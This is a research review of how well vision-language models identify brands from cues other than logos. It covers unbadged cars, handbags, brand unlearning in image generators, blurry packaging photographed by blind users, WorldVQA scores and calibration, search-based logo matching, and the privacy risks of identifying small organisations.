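The twelve brands were Adidas, Nike, Puma, Audi, BMW, Mercedes, Emirates, Singapore Airlines, Coca-Cola, Monster, Apple and McDonald's. Several product categories have only one or two brands. Apple is the only electronics brand and McDonald's the only fast-food chain, so a model that recognises a laptop or a burger can identify the brand by elimination, which inflates the hit rate.

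The list can also increase false positives. A plain silver laptop resembles Apple's products more than those of any other brand on the list, and the instructions described the model as an expert in brand recognition and called for the "single best brand label". They also directed it to consider silhouette, colour scheme and materials, which plain products have too. The options included "no brand" but not "another brand", and the instructions reserved "no brand" for pictures with no recognisable brand. A Toyota with its badge in full view would therefore have had no correct answer, whereas an open question would have allowed the model to answer "Toyota".

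Malarz and colleagues used four prompts. One was just "What do you see in the image?", but even that one came with the list of allowed labels. The study therefore doesn't show how often Qwen would name BMW for an unbadged car without that list, or how many false names it would give if it could choose any brand.

False positives don't show up in a test where every picture contains a brand. In separate results for images from the generator SDXL, a Gemma 3 model came first, averaging 95% across the twelve brands, ahead of a Qwen model with 90%. But in the comparison that included unbranded images, both Gemma 3 models had many more false positives than the Qwen models.

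### Fashion brands without logos

Image classifiers could recognise brands without a logo before today's vision-language models existed. In *Brand > Logo*, Kiapour and Piramuthu (2018) trained a neural network to distinguish 1,219 fashion brands, using about 3.8 million professional and amateur product photographs from an online marketplace. The network's first choice was right 47.1% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for random guessing.

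Kiapour and Piramuthu then looked more closely at handbags and purses. They asked five people to sort the test images by whether a logo was visible, and compared the network's results for each group:

| What the bag shows | Brand named correctly |
|---|---|
| A visible logo | 65.01% |
| A repeated logo or monogram | 68.67% |
| No visible logo | 54.46% |

About half of the bags had no visible logo. The network still named the brand correctly for more than half of these, and its accuracy was only about 11 points lower than for bags with an ordinary logo.

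The researchers also traced which parts of each picture contributed most to the network's answer. The evidence was concentrated in one place on bags with a logo, but spread over a larger area on bags without one, because the network had to combine weaker signals from the pattern, colour and shape. Some brands have very recognisable patterns, such as Vera Bradley's colourful florals and Bottega Veneta's woven leather. On some Tommy Hilfiger bags, the only clue was a strap with stripes in the company's colours, which gave the network a weak signal.

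This is better evidence than the BMW test in two ways: the products were real, and the network had to choose among far more brands. But Kiapour and Piramuthu compared different bags, so the 11-point gap doesn't measure the effect of removing a logo. The brands that sell bags without logos may have more distinctive designs. Malarz and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same cars with and without the roundel.

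If a brand's official pictures share a background or camera angle, the network may also have learned to recognise the photography as well as the bag. Because it trained on labelled examples of every brand in the test, its results don't show how well a general vision-language model would identify handbag brands, let alone a small maker absent from both models' training data.

### Erasing a brand from an image generator

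Malarz and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to judge methods of "unlearning", which try to stop an image generator from producing a brand's look when a prompt names the brand. Most of these methods change the generator itself. A simpler one, prompt negation, specifies what to leave out each time the generator makes an image. A good method should produce the same car without anything that identifies it as a BMW.

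The researchers measured two things. *B* is the share of images in which Qwen still chose the target brand. *S* is how similar the new picture is to the original, apart from the branding. If CLIP found too little similarity between the two, *S* was zero. Otherwise a vision-language model scored the pair from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore missing logos, and the researchers converted the score to a scale from 0 to 1. The overall score is the average of similarity and brand removal:

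*U* = ½*S* + ½(1 − *B*).

No method scored above 67%. The table shows some results for three generators, from the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the newer FLUX.1-dev. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the score for leaving every picture unchanged.

| Generator and method | *B* before | *B* after | *S* | *U* | *U* with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDD | 43.66% | 1.08% | 2.63% | 50.78% | 78.2% |
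| SDXL, ESDu | 58.39% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 50.00% | 70.8% |
| SDXL, UCE | 53.72% | 31.95% | 65.85% | 66.95% | 73.1% |
| FLUX.1-dev, prompt negation | 74.70% | 73.22% | 83.12% | 54.95% | 62.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev, EraseAnything | 69.70% | 57.70% | 71.18% | 56.74% | 65.2% |

SDD and ESDu removed almost every trace of the brands but ruined the pictures. Prompt negation preserved most of each picture but failed to remove the brand. UCE, the best method overall, still left a recognisable brand in nearly a third of the images.

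The overall score is hard to interpret. A method that turns every picture into noise gets 50% because it has removed the brand. Doing nothing scores higher than any of the methods in the full results, partly because the original generators often failed to draw a recognisable brand. A score of 67% therefore doesn't mean that a method worked two-thirds of the time, and the separate values of *B* and *S* are more informative. However, *B* counts only the target brand, so a method that turned a BMW into an Audi would appear to have removed the brand successfully.

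In *Obliviate* (2026), Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues report a newer method that did better on a narrower test. They extended the benchmark's Coca-Cola prompts and tested three generators of a different type. The method cut the share of images with a detectable Coca-Cola logo from 88–99% to 0.2–5%. General image quality dropped little in two of the generators and somewhat more in the third. But they asked the judging models only whether the logo was visible, so a red can with a white wave might have passed.

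The damage in the original benchmark may occur because a car's brand is partly in its shape, so a generator can't remove the BMW brand without changing the car. That would fit the result with the painted-out roundels. But the methods may also just be imprecise. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlearn in Context* that an instruction to forget a name doesn't specify which parts of a picture belong to it. A generator that unlearns "Barack Obama", for example, may also lose the suits and flags that often appear with him.

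Results for logos support this second explanation. In *LU-500*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on the logos of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, using about 9,600 prompts. A logo usually takes up a small part of a picture, and removing it shouldn't require changing the rest. Yet when they strengthened one method, the whole picture's similarity to the original fell from 0.94 to 0.75, almost exactly as much as the logo's, which fell from 0.79 to 0.60. Damage to the rest of a picture is therefore weak evidence that the brand was in the object's shape.

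## Packaging with the label partly hidden

Many food packages are plain boxes and tins that depend on a printed name for identification. In a photograph of a kitchen, that name may be blurred, sideways or partly outside the frame. Blind people often take pictures like this because they can't check a photograph before asking an app what is in it. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) used such pictures to measure how well vision-language models identify household products.

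### Blur, framing and rotation

The photographs came from VizWiz, a public collection of pictures taken by blind people. Garg and colleagues selected pictures of single packaged products that contained some text and that most crowdworkers had been able to describe. Four researchers labelled each picture with the product, brand and variety (for example soda, Sprite, zero) and dropped any they couldn't confidently identify. This left 729 photographs without faults and 1,130 with at least one clear fault, usually blur, bad framing or rotation.

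Four models, all now old, wrote captions: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B. The researchers checked the 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written which, and accepted a caption only if it had the right product, brand and variety.

| Fault | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini | Llama | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
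| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any fault | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
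| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

Poor framing is the fault most like a partly hidden label. When it was the only fault, GPT-4.1 still got about five photographs in six right, while Molmo got only half.

Garg and colleagues also report each fault's effect as a change in odds, which can make the effect seem larger than it is. For GPT-4.1, blur lowered the odds of a correct caption by 93.8%, from about 61 to 1 to just under 4 to 1. This is equivalent to a drop in accuracy from 98% to 79%.

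The table probably understates how often the models identified the brand, because a caption with the right brand and the wrong flavour counted as an error. For example, one blurred, sideways photograph showed a box of the chest-congestion medicine Mucinex with half the "M" out of the frame. GPT-4.1 and Gemini named Mucinex but left out "maximum strength", so both captions counted as errors. Llama and Molmo wrote "Aucinex", apparently copying the letters they could see without recognising a common American brand.

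The results don't show how well the models would do without any text, because the researchers chose photographs that contained some. The rows also cover different products, so part of the gap between rows may come from the packages rather than the faults.

### A cereal box with its name cut off

Two of the photographs show boxes of Honey Nut Cheerios, both with the brand's cartoon bee visible. All four models identified the cereal in the first. In the second, which cuts off more of the lettering, GPT-4.1 and Gemini still identified it, but Llama described a plastic container of Heinz baked beans and Molmo named Kellogg's Froot Loops.

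Molmo's caption mentions the bee and the slogan "America's Favorite Cereal", but the model evidently didn't connect the bee with Cheerios strongly enough to name the right cereal. It even described the honey dipper the bee was holding as a Froot Loop. Llama didn't identify the product as cereal at all, despite the mascot and the slogan.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini may have recognised the bee, but the box also showed its usual colours, a bowl of oat rings and the slogan. Painting out one of these cues at a time, as *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* did with the BMW badge, would show which ones the models needed.

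The two correct captions also give different weights for the box, 1 lb 5 oz from GPT-4.1 and 1 lb 1 oz from Gemini, so at least one model misread or invented the figure. The researchers accepted both captions because the product, brand and variety were right. A caption can therefore name the brand correctly and still get other details wrong.

Gemini, Llama, Molmo and GPT-4.1 all failed to identify a cropped box of Kellogg's Corn Pops that showed mainly a yellow background, parts of some large letters and a picture of cereal in milk. Gemini named Cap'n Crunch's Crunch Berries, Llama named Kraft macaroni and cheese, and Molmo named Coffee-Mate creamer. GPT-4.1 suggested corn flakes but didn't name a brand.

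### A yogurt that became chocolate, soda and coffee

The yogurt was a Yoplait with a pink top and a white ribbon on it, in a blurred photograph. The models' descriptions differed even on basic features:

| Model | Object | Colour | Brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Can | Pink top | None given |
| Gemini | Ball of chocolate in a wrapper | Pink | Godiva |
| Llama | Can | Red | Dr Pepper |
| Molmo | Bag of coffee | Red | Eight O'Clock Coffee |

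None of the models recognised a yogurt pot, so the shape didn't help them. Colour may have misled Llama and Molmo. Both reported red, and the brands they named, Dr Pepper and Eight O'Clock Coffee, use red packaging. GPT-4.1 correctly linked the ribbon to breast cancer awareness, but the ribbon was little help in identifying the brand because many brands can print it.

Gemini's output described the word "GODIVA" in white lettering, and Llama's described "Dr Pepper" written in white on the can. These errors resemble the false text that Li and colleagues found with logos that contain no text, but here the names were clearly wrong.

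Garg and colleagues marked all four captions as incorrect, including GPT-4.1's, which said that the brand wasn't identifiable. A user would be much better off with that answer than with "Godiva". The accuracy figures don't separate captions that left out the brand from captions that named the wrong one, so they can't show how often the models misled the user.

The instructions may also have encouraged guessing. They called for the brand but ruled out mentioning blur or saying that an object was only partly visible, so a model that followed them could not easily explain why its answer was uncertain.

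### Why packages are hard to tell apart

Variants of the same brand often differ by only a few words on the label. A model can recognise a Coca-Cola can from a distance and still be unable to tell Diet Coke from Coke Zero. For a tray of ground beef labelled 90% lean, GPT-4.1 and Molmo both reported 93% and Gemini reported 96%.

A brand can also appear in unexpected colours. One photograph showed a blue twelve-pack of Sprite Zero with the word "Sprite" cut off. Three models called it Pepsi and GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper. Sprite is better known for green and Pepsi for blue, so a model that relied on the usual colours would guess Pepsi. A redesign could cause the same problem, because the training data would still contain pictures of the brand's old packaging.

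Shops' own brands often borrow the colours and layout of the leading product, so a model may guess the leader's name instead. Models can also confuse the two for other reasons. Molmo labelled a carton of O Organics almond milk as Horizon Organic, although the two brands' cartons looked completely different. Garg and colleagues attribute the error to the word "organics".

Shops' own brands can also use one design for a whole range of products. Shown a blurred can of Walmart's Great Value kidney beans, Llama named the brand correctly but called the contents tomato soup. The brand may matter more for privacy than the contents, because a Great Value can suggests that somebody in the household shops at Walmart. A box of Cheerios would reveal less about where they shop, since many shops sell it.

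### Choosing from a catalogue

A shop already has a list of what it sells, so a model can match a picture to that list instead of recalling the product's name from memory. Maminta and Atienza (2026) tested this approach in *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models*. They used 190 open CLIP-type models, which compare pictures with text, and gave them pictures of groceries and a catalogue of 409 products, each with a short written description.

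Each model scores how closely the picture's vector **v** matches a description's vector **t**:

s(**v**, **t**) = (**v** · **t**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**t**‖).

It then ranks all 409 products by score. The best model, a version of Google's SigLIP 2, put the right product first for 77.0% of the pictures and in the top five for 94.5%. Random guessing would achieve about 0.2% and 1.2%. A common size of the original CLIP model put the right product first for 56.8%.

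In Maminta and Atienza's results, the best model fails to rank the right product first in 23.0% of cases. They write 17.5%, which counts only the cases where the right product was in the top five but not first. In the other 5.5%, it wasn't in the top five.

Their example of a near miss is a red can of chicken corn chowder. The model ranked chicken and dumplings first and the chowder second, and its top five were all soups in red packaging. Garg and colleagues also tested Campbell's Chunky Chicken Corn Chowder, and none of the four models identified a blurred can of it. In both cases the general type of product is much easier to recognise than the flavour.

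A catalogue makes the task easier because it supplies the names, along with descriptions that emphasise colour, shape, size and packaging as well as brand. A model that has never learned a brand could still match a picture of a green tin to the words "green tin". The list of brand names that Jia and colleagues used for advertisements included no such descriptions.

A catalogue also makes updates easier, because the shop can add or rewrite a description without retraining the model. Maminta and Atienza point out that new products and redesigns appear daily, which makes classifiers with a fixed set of answers impractical. But somebody has to keep the catalogue current, because a description such as "red can" becomes misleading once the can turns blue.

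However, a ranking without a "none of these" option still puts some product first when the right one isn't in the catalogue. The test also used front-facing pictures with the printed names visible, and a catalogue far smaller than a supermarket's. Its results are therefore not evidence that a model could find the right product when the label is hidden.

### Colour as a cue

To identify a brand by its colour, a model must perceive the colour accurately and associate it with the brand. *ColorBench*, by Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), tested the first ability in 32 models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 82.9% at recognising colours, compared with 92.0% for people. Matching a plain patch to its exact colour code was harder, and the best score was 63.5%. The exact shade matters because several companies may use red, each in its own shade.

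Liang and colleagues also tested whether colour affected answers when it shouldn't. They took 493 pictures, made nine recoloured versions of each and asked a question whose answer didn't depend on colour, such as how many objects there were. A model passed only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions. GPT-4o passed on 46.2% of the pictures, or 69.9% when it reasoned step by step, while the best open model passed on 86.2%. A model that often makes mistakes when colours change might also have trouble recognising a familiar product in a new package.

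Another experiment used grey versions of the pictures. Accuracy fell on most of the colour tasks, so the models had been using colour. It generally rose on optical illusions and camouflaged animals, where colour is misleading. None of the benchmark's eleven tasks involves identifying a brand, and the models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

A newer study suggests colour may be a weaker cue in the background. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) trained small classifiers to read colours from the output of eleven image encoders. For encoders trained with text, such as CLIP, the classifiers were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate on the colour of the main object than on that of the background. For encoders trained to reconstruct missing parts of images, accuracy was almost the same on both. Since many vision-language models use text-trained encoders, they may retain less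 about the colours of a cereal box on a distant shelf. But the study tested only basic colour names and didn't test background objects separately.

*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* covers the second ability, associating a colour with a name. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) had 325 people and 162 CLIP-type models match 100 words to the 480 coloured squares of a game board. The most common choices of the people and the models were neighbouring pinks for "Barbie" and the same yellow for "Pikachu". The models did worse with "Stitch", the blue alien from a Disney film, choosing a greyish blue that they also chose for "toad", "rage" and "apple".

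That greyish blue seems to be a default for words without a strong colour association. To check for such defaults, the researchers also gave the models meaningless inputs, such as random strings of letters. For these, 44 of the 162 models repeatedly gave the same strong colour, so some apparent matches for real words may be luck.

Even a genuine match for "Barbie" wouldn't show that a model can identify Barbie from pink. The test starts with a name and looks for a colour, while identifying a brand from its packaging means starting with the packaging and finding the name. Most pink things have nothing to do with Barbie, even though most people picture Barbie as pink.

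No published test appears to show a model only a brand's colours, without its shapes or lettering, and ask it to identify the brand. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) does nearly the opposite by testing shape. It includes pictures in which scenery, such as a forest or clouds, forms the outline of a logo, and the model chooses from a list that includes 21 brands and organisations.

To test the role of colour, researchers could show models stripes or blocks in a brand's exact shades and proportions, first alone and then with the type of product stated. They would also need to include colour combinations that belong to no brand, to measure how often a model names a brand anyway. Without such a test, the Sprite and yogurt errors are only hints that models use colour to choose a brand.

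### Why blind users need the brand

Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used AI to describe pictures. Of these, 66 used it at least weekly to identify products, and 59 relied mostly or entirely on AI to read food labels. Their most frequent complaint was that captions were accurate but left out essential information, such as the brand or variety. One respondent's app would identify a can of beans, but not the kind of beans.

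The alternative is often to ask a sighted person, which also means giving up some privacy. When personal privacy mattered most, 48 of the 86 preferred to use only AI, often because they found it embarrassing to discuss personal matters with someone else. If AI companies tried to protect people in photographs by stopping their models from naming brands, these users would lose help with packages they are holding.

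A confident mistake could also harm them the most. One respondent, whose husband was severely allergic to peaches, used an app that identified canned pears as peaches. Another was given medicine names completely different from those on the packet. Yet 39 of the 86 respondents relied mostly or entirely on AI for medicine labels, and more than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

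Captions that passed the researchers' checks could still contain this kind of mistake. For a second photograph of the Mucinex box, showing the whole name, GPT-4.1 reported 14 tablets and Gemini reported 10. At least one count was wrong, but the researchers marked both captions as correct.

Garg and colleagues suggest that models should leave out uncertain details and give the rest. For the yogurt, that might mean describing the pink top and the ribbon, saying that the brand is too blurred to read, and asking for another photograph. They also suggest using an image generator to fill in the missing part of a badly framed package before captioning it. That seems riskier, because the generator would have to make up the missing words, and the captioning model might then present them as the real label.

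## Little-known brands and small organisations

Models have had few chances to learn the logo of a little-known business such as a neighbourhood bakery. The most detailed evidence on how well models name less familiar things comes from WorldVQA, a test released in February 2026 by Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

### How WorldVQA works

In *WorldVQA*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure only what models have memorised about how things look. Each of the 3,500 questions has a picture, and the model has to supply the answer itself. They excluded questions that required arithmetic, several steps of reasoning or reading, and rejected pictures with labels, watermarks or other text that gave away the answer. They also compared the pictures with large public collections of web images and replaced near-duplicates, to make models less likely to succeed by remembering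 a particular picture.

The nine categories are nature, geography, culture, objects, transport, entertainment, sports, people, and brands (which includes logos and graphic design). Brands make up 7.43% of the test, or about 260 questions. In one published example, the model has to identify the logo of the airline EgyptAir. In another, it has to name the medium an advertisement uses ("direct-mail advertisement"), so some questions in the category don't involve naming a brand.

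Vague answers count as wrong, such as "dog" for a picture of a Bichon Frise and, presumably, "an airline" for EgyptAir.

Zhou and colleagues set the difficulty levels by giving all the candidate questions to five leading models. They discarded the questions that all five answered correctly and labelled the rest easy if more than three models were right, medium if one or two were right and hard if none was. (Read literally, these definitions leave out questions that exactly three models got right.) They then removed some of the easy questions at random, which left a test that was 31% easy, 41% medium and 28% hard.

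This selection lowers the scores. The test leaves out the brands that every model identified, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model can identify half of all brands. If one of the five sorting models were also run on the final test, it would score close to zero on the hard questions, so its total could hardly exceed 72%.

The researchers publish no accuracy figures by difficulty level, for brands or anything else. Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* says that separating common from rare knowledge makes it possible to measure how performance declines, but it gives no such breakdown either.

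### Scores for brands

The main score is accuracy, *A*, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Because some models decline to answer more often than others, Zhou and colleagues also report *P*, the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. The published F-scores match the harmonic mean of the two:

*F* = 2*AP* / (*A* + *P*).

GPT-5.1, for example, declined 16.3% of the questions. It was right on 24.5% of all questions and 29.3% of those it attempted, which gives an F-score of 26.7%. For individual categories, the researchers report only F-scores.

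| Model | Accuracy, overall | F-score, overall | F-score, brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 47.5% | 52.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 37.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 28.7% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 23.5% | 22.3% |

The overall figures leave out the people category, because several companies' models refused so many of its questions.

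Most models did better on brands than overall, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by about ten points. The test has only about 260 brand questions, so each brand score has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, and the results can't show whether Kimi or Gemini is better at identifying brands. The difference between those two and Qwen3-VL is much too large to be chance.

An older Qwen model named about 79% of the logos in the test by Cohen and colleagues, where the logo often included the brand's name. WorldVQA removes the lettering and the easiest questions, which probably explains much of the difference in scores.

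Moonshot also had a stake in the result. Its researchers used Kimi and GPT to suggest additional entities from around the world, and a model may be more likely to suggest entities that appeared in its training data, which could have helped Kimi K2.5 slightly.

Newer models have higher scores, though none of the developers reports brands separately. On a version called ForceAnswer, which presumably requires an answer to every question, Kimi reported 51.0% for Kimi K3 by July 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 39.1% and GPT-5.5 38.5%. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* reports 53.0% for Seed2.1 Pro, 44.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34.6% for GPT-5.5. An earlier ByteDance Seed table lists 30.2% for GPT-5.4. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, since a model that has to guess will sometimes guess right. Still, the best scores have passed 50%, with no sign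 that they have reached a limit.

### Confidence and accuracy

Zhou and colleagues also had the models state their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100%. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (|*Bₘ*| / *N*) × |acc(*Bₘ*) − conf(*Bₘ*)|.

Here |*Bₘ*| is the number of answers in group *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, acc is the group's accuracy and conf is its average stated confidence. The result is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ideally zero. A second measure, the slope, is how many points accuracy rises for each one-point rise in confidence, ideally 1.

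| Model | Average gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 points | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.3 points | 0.396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0 points | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 69.0 points | 0.252 |

All the models were badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence for more than 85% of its answers. If its accuracy was about the same as in the main test (47.4%), at most about 56% of those answers were right (47.4 / 85), even if they included every correct answer. These figures cover the whole test, and the models may be better calibrated on brands. But a stated confidence of 95% is weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro has named an unfamiliar emblem correctly.

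### Why rare names are harder

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the hard questions were about rare things. They looked up each entity in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, an open model of the same type as CLIP, and ranked the entities by how often the terms occur. The easy questions, which all five sorting models had answered correctly, were mostly about very common terms, while the medium and hard questions were about progressively rarer ones.

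That fits the way models learn names from captioned pictures. The brands in WorldVQA also tended to be more common than the entities in most other categories. This may be why models scored higher on them, and logos themselves may be no easier to learn.

How often a name appears in text is only a rough guide to whether a model can identify the brand from an image. If customers have written hundreds of online reviews of a bakery but posted no pictures of its paper bags, a model might be able to describe the bakery's bread when given the name but be unable to identify the bakery from the wheatsheaf on its bags.

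A model working from memory will probably fail to identify most private entities. Given a small bakery's wheatsheaf logo, it may describe the wheatsheaf without naming anyone, or it may name a better-known bakery with a similar emblem. WorldVQA can't measure how often each happens, because even its rare entities, such as the national airline EgyptAir, are public enough for annotators to have found them in reference lists and on trusted websites.

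### Not learned or not found

If a model cannot name a bakery from memory, only further training or a new model can change that, but a search system that cannot find the bakery can start to succeed on the day the bakery puts a picture of its bags online.

One way to separate the two failures is to ask a model the same questions with no help, with a search system, and with the correct evidence. If the model fails alone but succeeds with the evidence, it lacked the knowledge. If it also fails with the search system, the search probably didn't find the right page. *M3-VQA* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used these three conditions with pictures of logos, people, food and other subjects. The best model scored 32.6% unaided. Models improved markedly with the correct evidence, and retrieval also helped, particularly when the model planned its searches in stages. Most of the questions required several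 facts about several entities, so they were much harder than naming a logo.

Models can struggle to identify rare entities even when they can search for information. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that retrieves outside information to answer questions about pictures. On one benchmark, its accuracy was 42.7% for entities with at least 100 mentions in Wikipedia and 14.2% for those with fewer than ten. In a hand-checked sample of 500 errors on another benchmark, the largest group (38%) came from poor retrieval of rare entities, while 7% came from confusing similar-looking things. A typical local bakery has no Wikipedia mentions, so identifying it would require a search that covers business websites, maps and social media.

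### What search adds

*Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of search on a test called LiveVQA. The test uses news articles, videos and academic papers published between April 2024 and May 2025, so much of the material was too new for the models to have learned. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 correctly identified the subject of a news picture.

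| Subject | No search | Text search | Image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 27.0% | 25.0% | 42.0% |
| People | 6.3% | 2.7% | 35.8% |
| Events | 15.2% | 13.6% | 33.1% |
| Objects | 35.9% | 34.6% | 50.0% |
| Places | 38.8% | 36.4% | 42.9% |
| Organisations | 50.7% | 48.5% | 55.9% |

Text search didn't help, probably because a model has to put the picture into words before it can search. "Bakery with a wheatsheaf logo" describes thousands of businesses, and the model doesn't have the name that would narrow the search. An image search can use the logo itself.

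In a food example from *M4-RAG* (2026), a model shown an Indian rice dish guessed "Yellow Rice" or "Biryani", both without retrieval and with text-only retrieval. It gave the correct name, "Chitranna", when the system could also retrieve by image.

Image search helped only slightly with identifying organisations in LiveVQA. Judging by the percentages, there were about 68 such questions, so it added only three or four correct answers. GPT-4.1 identified half of the organisations without image search, presumably because organisations in international news tend to be well known. On harder questions that required further inference and had an organisation as the answer, image search raised accuracy from 11.7% to 23.5%.

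The choice of questions also favoured search. Fu and colleagues kept only questions that a person could answer within ten minutes using a web browser and reverse image search, which excluded firms that nobody could find online in that time. They removed questions that half of a small group of leading models could already answer.

A larger successor, LiveVQA-W, covers ten languages. For *Worldwide LiveVQA*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 234,000 images from news sites, YouTube and academic platforms between August and December 2025, and tested 15 models. The models did little better than chance without search. With search, their accuracy in English was nearly double that in the other languages. A bakery in Portugal may therefore be harder to find than one in the United States, even if both have websites.

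Huang and colleagues also trained the models on the new knowledge. The models recalled more afterwards, but often failed when the researchers reworded the question or rotated or flipped the picture. This weakness would matter for incidental cues, because background objects in photographs are often at an angle.

LiveVQA and LiveVQA-W mostly test whether models can handle recent material, which isn't the same as obscure material. A famous company's new logo will soon be in thousands of captioned pictures, but a small bakery's logo may never be, even after fifty years in business.

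WorldVQA is a better test of how models handle obscure subjects, and developers have also run it with search. StepFun's *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports scores with visual search of 58.1% for its own model, 56.0% for Kimi K2.6 and 54.6% for GPT-5.5, so all three still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. ByteDance's figure for GPT-5.5, apparently without search, was 34.6%. This suggests that search adds about 20 points, although the two companies may have used different settings. StepFun presents search as a way to make up for what a relatively small model hasn't memorised.

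### Matching a logo it has never learned

Online marketplaces need to recognise far more brands than a model can memorise. Liang, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Logo-VGR*, cite about 88.2 million active trademark registrations worldwide and more than five million brands on TikTok. The researchers, from Nankai University and TikTok's owner ByteDance, replaced the question "Which brand is this?" with a comparison:

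1. A detector finds possible logos in a product picture and crops them.
2. A retrieval system compares the crops with a database on the scale of a million logos and returns three candidate brands.
3. A vision-language model compares the product with the three stored logos and picks one, or "None of the above".

This is reference matching, so the model doesn't need to have learned the brand.

Liang and colleagues trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family to locate logos. They then gave the models 7,409 comparison questions covering 373 brands, and rewarded them for choosing the right brand, locating the logo and explaining the match well. A separate test used 1,814 questions about 109 brands that were not in the training set.

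| Model | Brands in training set | New brands |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 67.18% | 81.72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained only to copy correct answers | 82.46% | 78.68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Logo-VGR | 83.25% | 91.98% |
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 67.93% | 90.49% |

Training the 7B model only to copy correct answers made it better on familiar brands but worse on new ones. Logo-VGR improved its results on both, which suggests that the model learned something about comparing logos in general.

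The new brands were left out of this training, but some were probably in Qwen's earlier training data. GPT-4.1 did almost as well with no extra training. Liang and colleagues also think the new brands were easier, because less popular logos have fewer variations and attract fewer counterfeits. That would explain why the models without the extra training scored higher on them.

The 91.98% is also a closed-set score. It measures the final choice among four options and doesn't measure how often the retrieval system would find the right candidate for an obscure brand. A database with one logo for each of a million brands would miss at least four-fifths of the brands on TikTok. A bakery that sells only over the counter might not be in any such database.

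### A cup from an unknown café

Suppose someone posts a photograph of their desk with a takeaway cup at the edge. The cup is cream, with half of a dark green emblem visible, showing the head and neck of a heron inside part of a ring. It comes from a café, invented for this example, that has only one shop.

A model asked to name a little-known café from a photo of a paper cup with a green ring might answer "Starbucks" from memory, because the design is familiar. If it is confident enough, it may not search at all. *NAVIGATE* is a benchmark that uses ambiguous pictures to test how well models decide when to search.

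A system that does search could proceed as follows:

1. It crops and enlarges the emblem, and runs a reverse image search. The results include a bird charity, a brewery and some stock drawings, because half a heron looks like many other herons.
2. It looks for something to narrow the search. A tram ticket beside the cup names a city, so it searches for cafés in that city with a heron logo.
3. It finds three candidates and compares the cup with their published logos. Only one has a heron with a crest that crosses the ring in the same place.
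4. It checks a customer's photograph on a review site, which shows the same cream cup with the whole emblem.

The model named a café that it had never learned. It recognised the heron as the café's emblem only once it had the café's own logo for comparison. Since the café has only one shop, its name also identifies an address.

The search can also miss the right café and lead the model to name another one. As an invented example, suppose the right café is among the three candidates for 60 of 100 such photographs, and the model picks it in 54 of them and answers "none of these" in the other six. In the remaining 40, the right café isn't among the candidates, but the model accepts a similar logo in 12. The system then gives 66 names, of which 54 (82%) are right. Even a correct name wouldn't identify the person who bought the coffee.

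### Testing with truly private organisations

No published test appears to measure how well models identify truly private entities. WorldVQA draws on reference lists, LiveVQA on material people can find online, and Logo-VGR on brands sold through a marketplace.

Building such a test from real photographs would be hard to justify. Researchers would need pictures of lanyards, cups and school jumpers, each labelled with the right employer, café or school, and that collection could help a stalker. If it were published, companies could also train new models on it, which would make the organisations easier to recognise and invalidate the test. Keeping the collection private would reduce these risks, but researchers would usually still have to send the pictures to the companies that run the models.

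The owner of a small firm can consent to the use of its logo, but not on behalf of an employee whose kitchen is in the photograph. Leaving out every case where someone might object would remove many of the most important ones.

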